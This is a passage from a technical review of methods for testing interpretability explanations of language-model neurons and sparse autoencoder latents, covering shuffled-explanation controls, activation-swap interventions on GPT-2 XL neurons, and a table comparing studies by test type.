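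They also built artificial data in which they knew the true features. Three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7–9% of these features. Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee the right features, so a description can be accurate for a latent that corresponds to nothing the original model uses.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) ran similar checks on images, comparing trained autoencoders with an untrained one and with random activations. The untrained autoencoder scored higher than the trained ones on one existing measure, but several measures based on labelled concepts clearly distinguished the trained autoencoders from the untrained one.

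Shuffling the explanations tests whether a scorer uses them. Chen gave the commercial model Jev OpenAI's explanations of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons and had it simulate the neurons' activations. The average correlation between simulated and real activations was 0.197 with the right explanations and 0.017 with shuffled ones, so the explanations contain information about these neurons. GPT-4 had scored 0.160. Jev scored higher mostly because it better predicted which excerpts activated a neuron, rather than which tokens within them did.

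Chen also trained a small scorer on stored snippets for autoencoder latents without showing it any explanations. On snippets for new latents, it scored 83% as high as the same model trained with explanations. Shortcuts like these can raise scores without changing which latents rank highest. Jev's scores for 49 latents on stored snippets and on ordinary text had a rank correlation of 0.73, and Chen's test did not show that the position clue had changed the latents' ranking.

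### Swapping a neuron's activation

An explanation can predict when a neuron fires even if the neuron has little effect on the output. Huang and colleagues therefore tested OpenAI's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons both on text and by intervening on the neurons. In the text tests, they found that neurons often failed to fire on the inputs their labels described and often fired on other inputs.

Even for that test, they had to decide which inputs each label covers. The label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" might or might not include question marks. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to", as in "pizza and related food items", which could mean Italian food, pizza ingredients or both. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language might be better. Semantic regexes are a step toward one, but someone still has to decide what belongs in each category.

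To test a neuron labeled "years" by intervention, researchers could run the model on "The year after 2000 is" and record the neuron's activation. They would then run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's activation with the recorded one. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses for this task, the model should output 2001. If it still outputs 2024, the label has failed this test.

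The researchers grouped neurons whose labels concerned numbers, verbs, times or places, which covered about 27% of all labels. They chose tasks that the model could solve and that depended on these concepts, such as converting miles to kilometres, choosing the right verb tense and naming a country's capital. For each task, they ranked the neurons by how well their labels had scored. They swapped the activations of the top 1% of neurons, then of larger shares up to 100%, and counted how often the answer changed as expected.

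Neurons chosen by their labels did no better than randomly chosen neurons on most tasks. Those labeled for numbers were an exception, but even they did much worse than neurons chosen because their activations on the test inputs matched the concept. This second baseline had the advantage of using the test inputs, but its success shows that the tasks could detect neurons with an effect, so the tasks alone don't explain the labels' failure.

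In the first layer, 80% of the effect came from the 20% of neurons whose activations best matched the concept, which is still hundreds of neurons. In the middle and later layers, the researchers had to change neurons in several consecutive layers to see an effect. They found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the model's answer in the expected way.

Some of the labels may still be right, since changing one neuron may do nothing if others carry the same information. Shilov and colleagues found such a case in Llama 3.1 8B, where removing any one of six neurons barely mattered but removing all six did. Huang and colleagues' result is stronger evidence against using the labels to choose neurons to edit, since a random choice would usually have worked as well.

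Tests on text are harder to interpret for groups of neurons than for single neurons. Huang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to predict whether a label applied from the activations of several neurons. With one neuron, its average F1 was 0.60 for neurons with the right label and 0.29 for random neurons. With 16 neurons, the scores were 0.73 and 0.69. The classifier could detect the concept to some extent from almost any 16 neurons, so a high score is weak evidence that those neurons have the right labels.

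### Tests by type of explanation

The table lists a main study for each type of explanation. "None" means the study did not run that test. An intervention here means a change to an activation or weight inside the model, not to its input text. No study in the table measured an explanation's precision on random text for transformer neurons.

| Explanation | Units studied | Test inputs | Held out | Random text | Intervention |
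|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prose labels (Huang and colleagues) | GPT-2 XL neurons | Sentences written to fit the label, and corpus text that activates the neuron | Yes | None | Swapped activations |
| Logical formulas (Mu and Andreas) | Units of an image classifier and a recurrent sentence classifier | The inputs used in the search, and a few edited by hand | Edited inputs only | None beyond the inputs used in the search | None |
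| Neuron graphs (Foote and colleagues) | Neurons of a six-layer transformer | Ten of the 20 texts with the strongest activations | Yes | None | None |
| N-grams with wildcards (Gao and colleagues) | GPT-2 small latents | Random activations for recall, and passages with predicted firings for precision | Yes, for recall | Only when running the model on its explanations | Replaced latents with predictions |
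| Semantic regexes (Boggust and colleagues) | GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B latents | Texts written to fit the description, and real texts | Written texts | As negative examples | Strengthened or removed latents |
| Several prose descriptions (Kopf and colleagues) | Neurons and latents of four language models | Texts written to fit each description | Yes | As controls | None |
| Vocabulary channels (Avrahamy and colleagues) | Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B neurons | Sentences written to fit the description, and activating texts | Written sentences | None | Removed parts of the neuron's weights |
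| Overlapping neuron groups (Shafran and colleagues) | Groups of neurons, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B | Sentences written to fit the description | Yes | None | Amplified groups |
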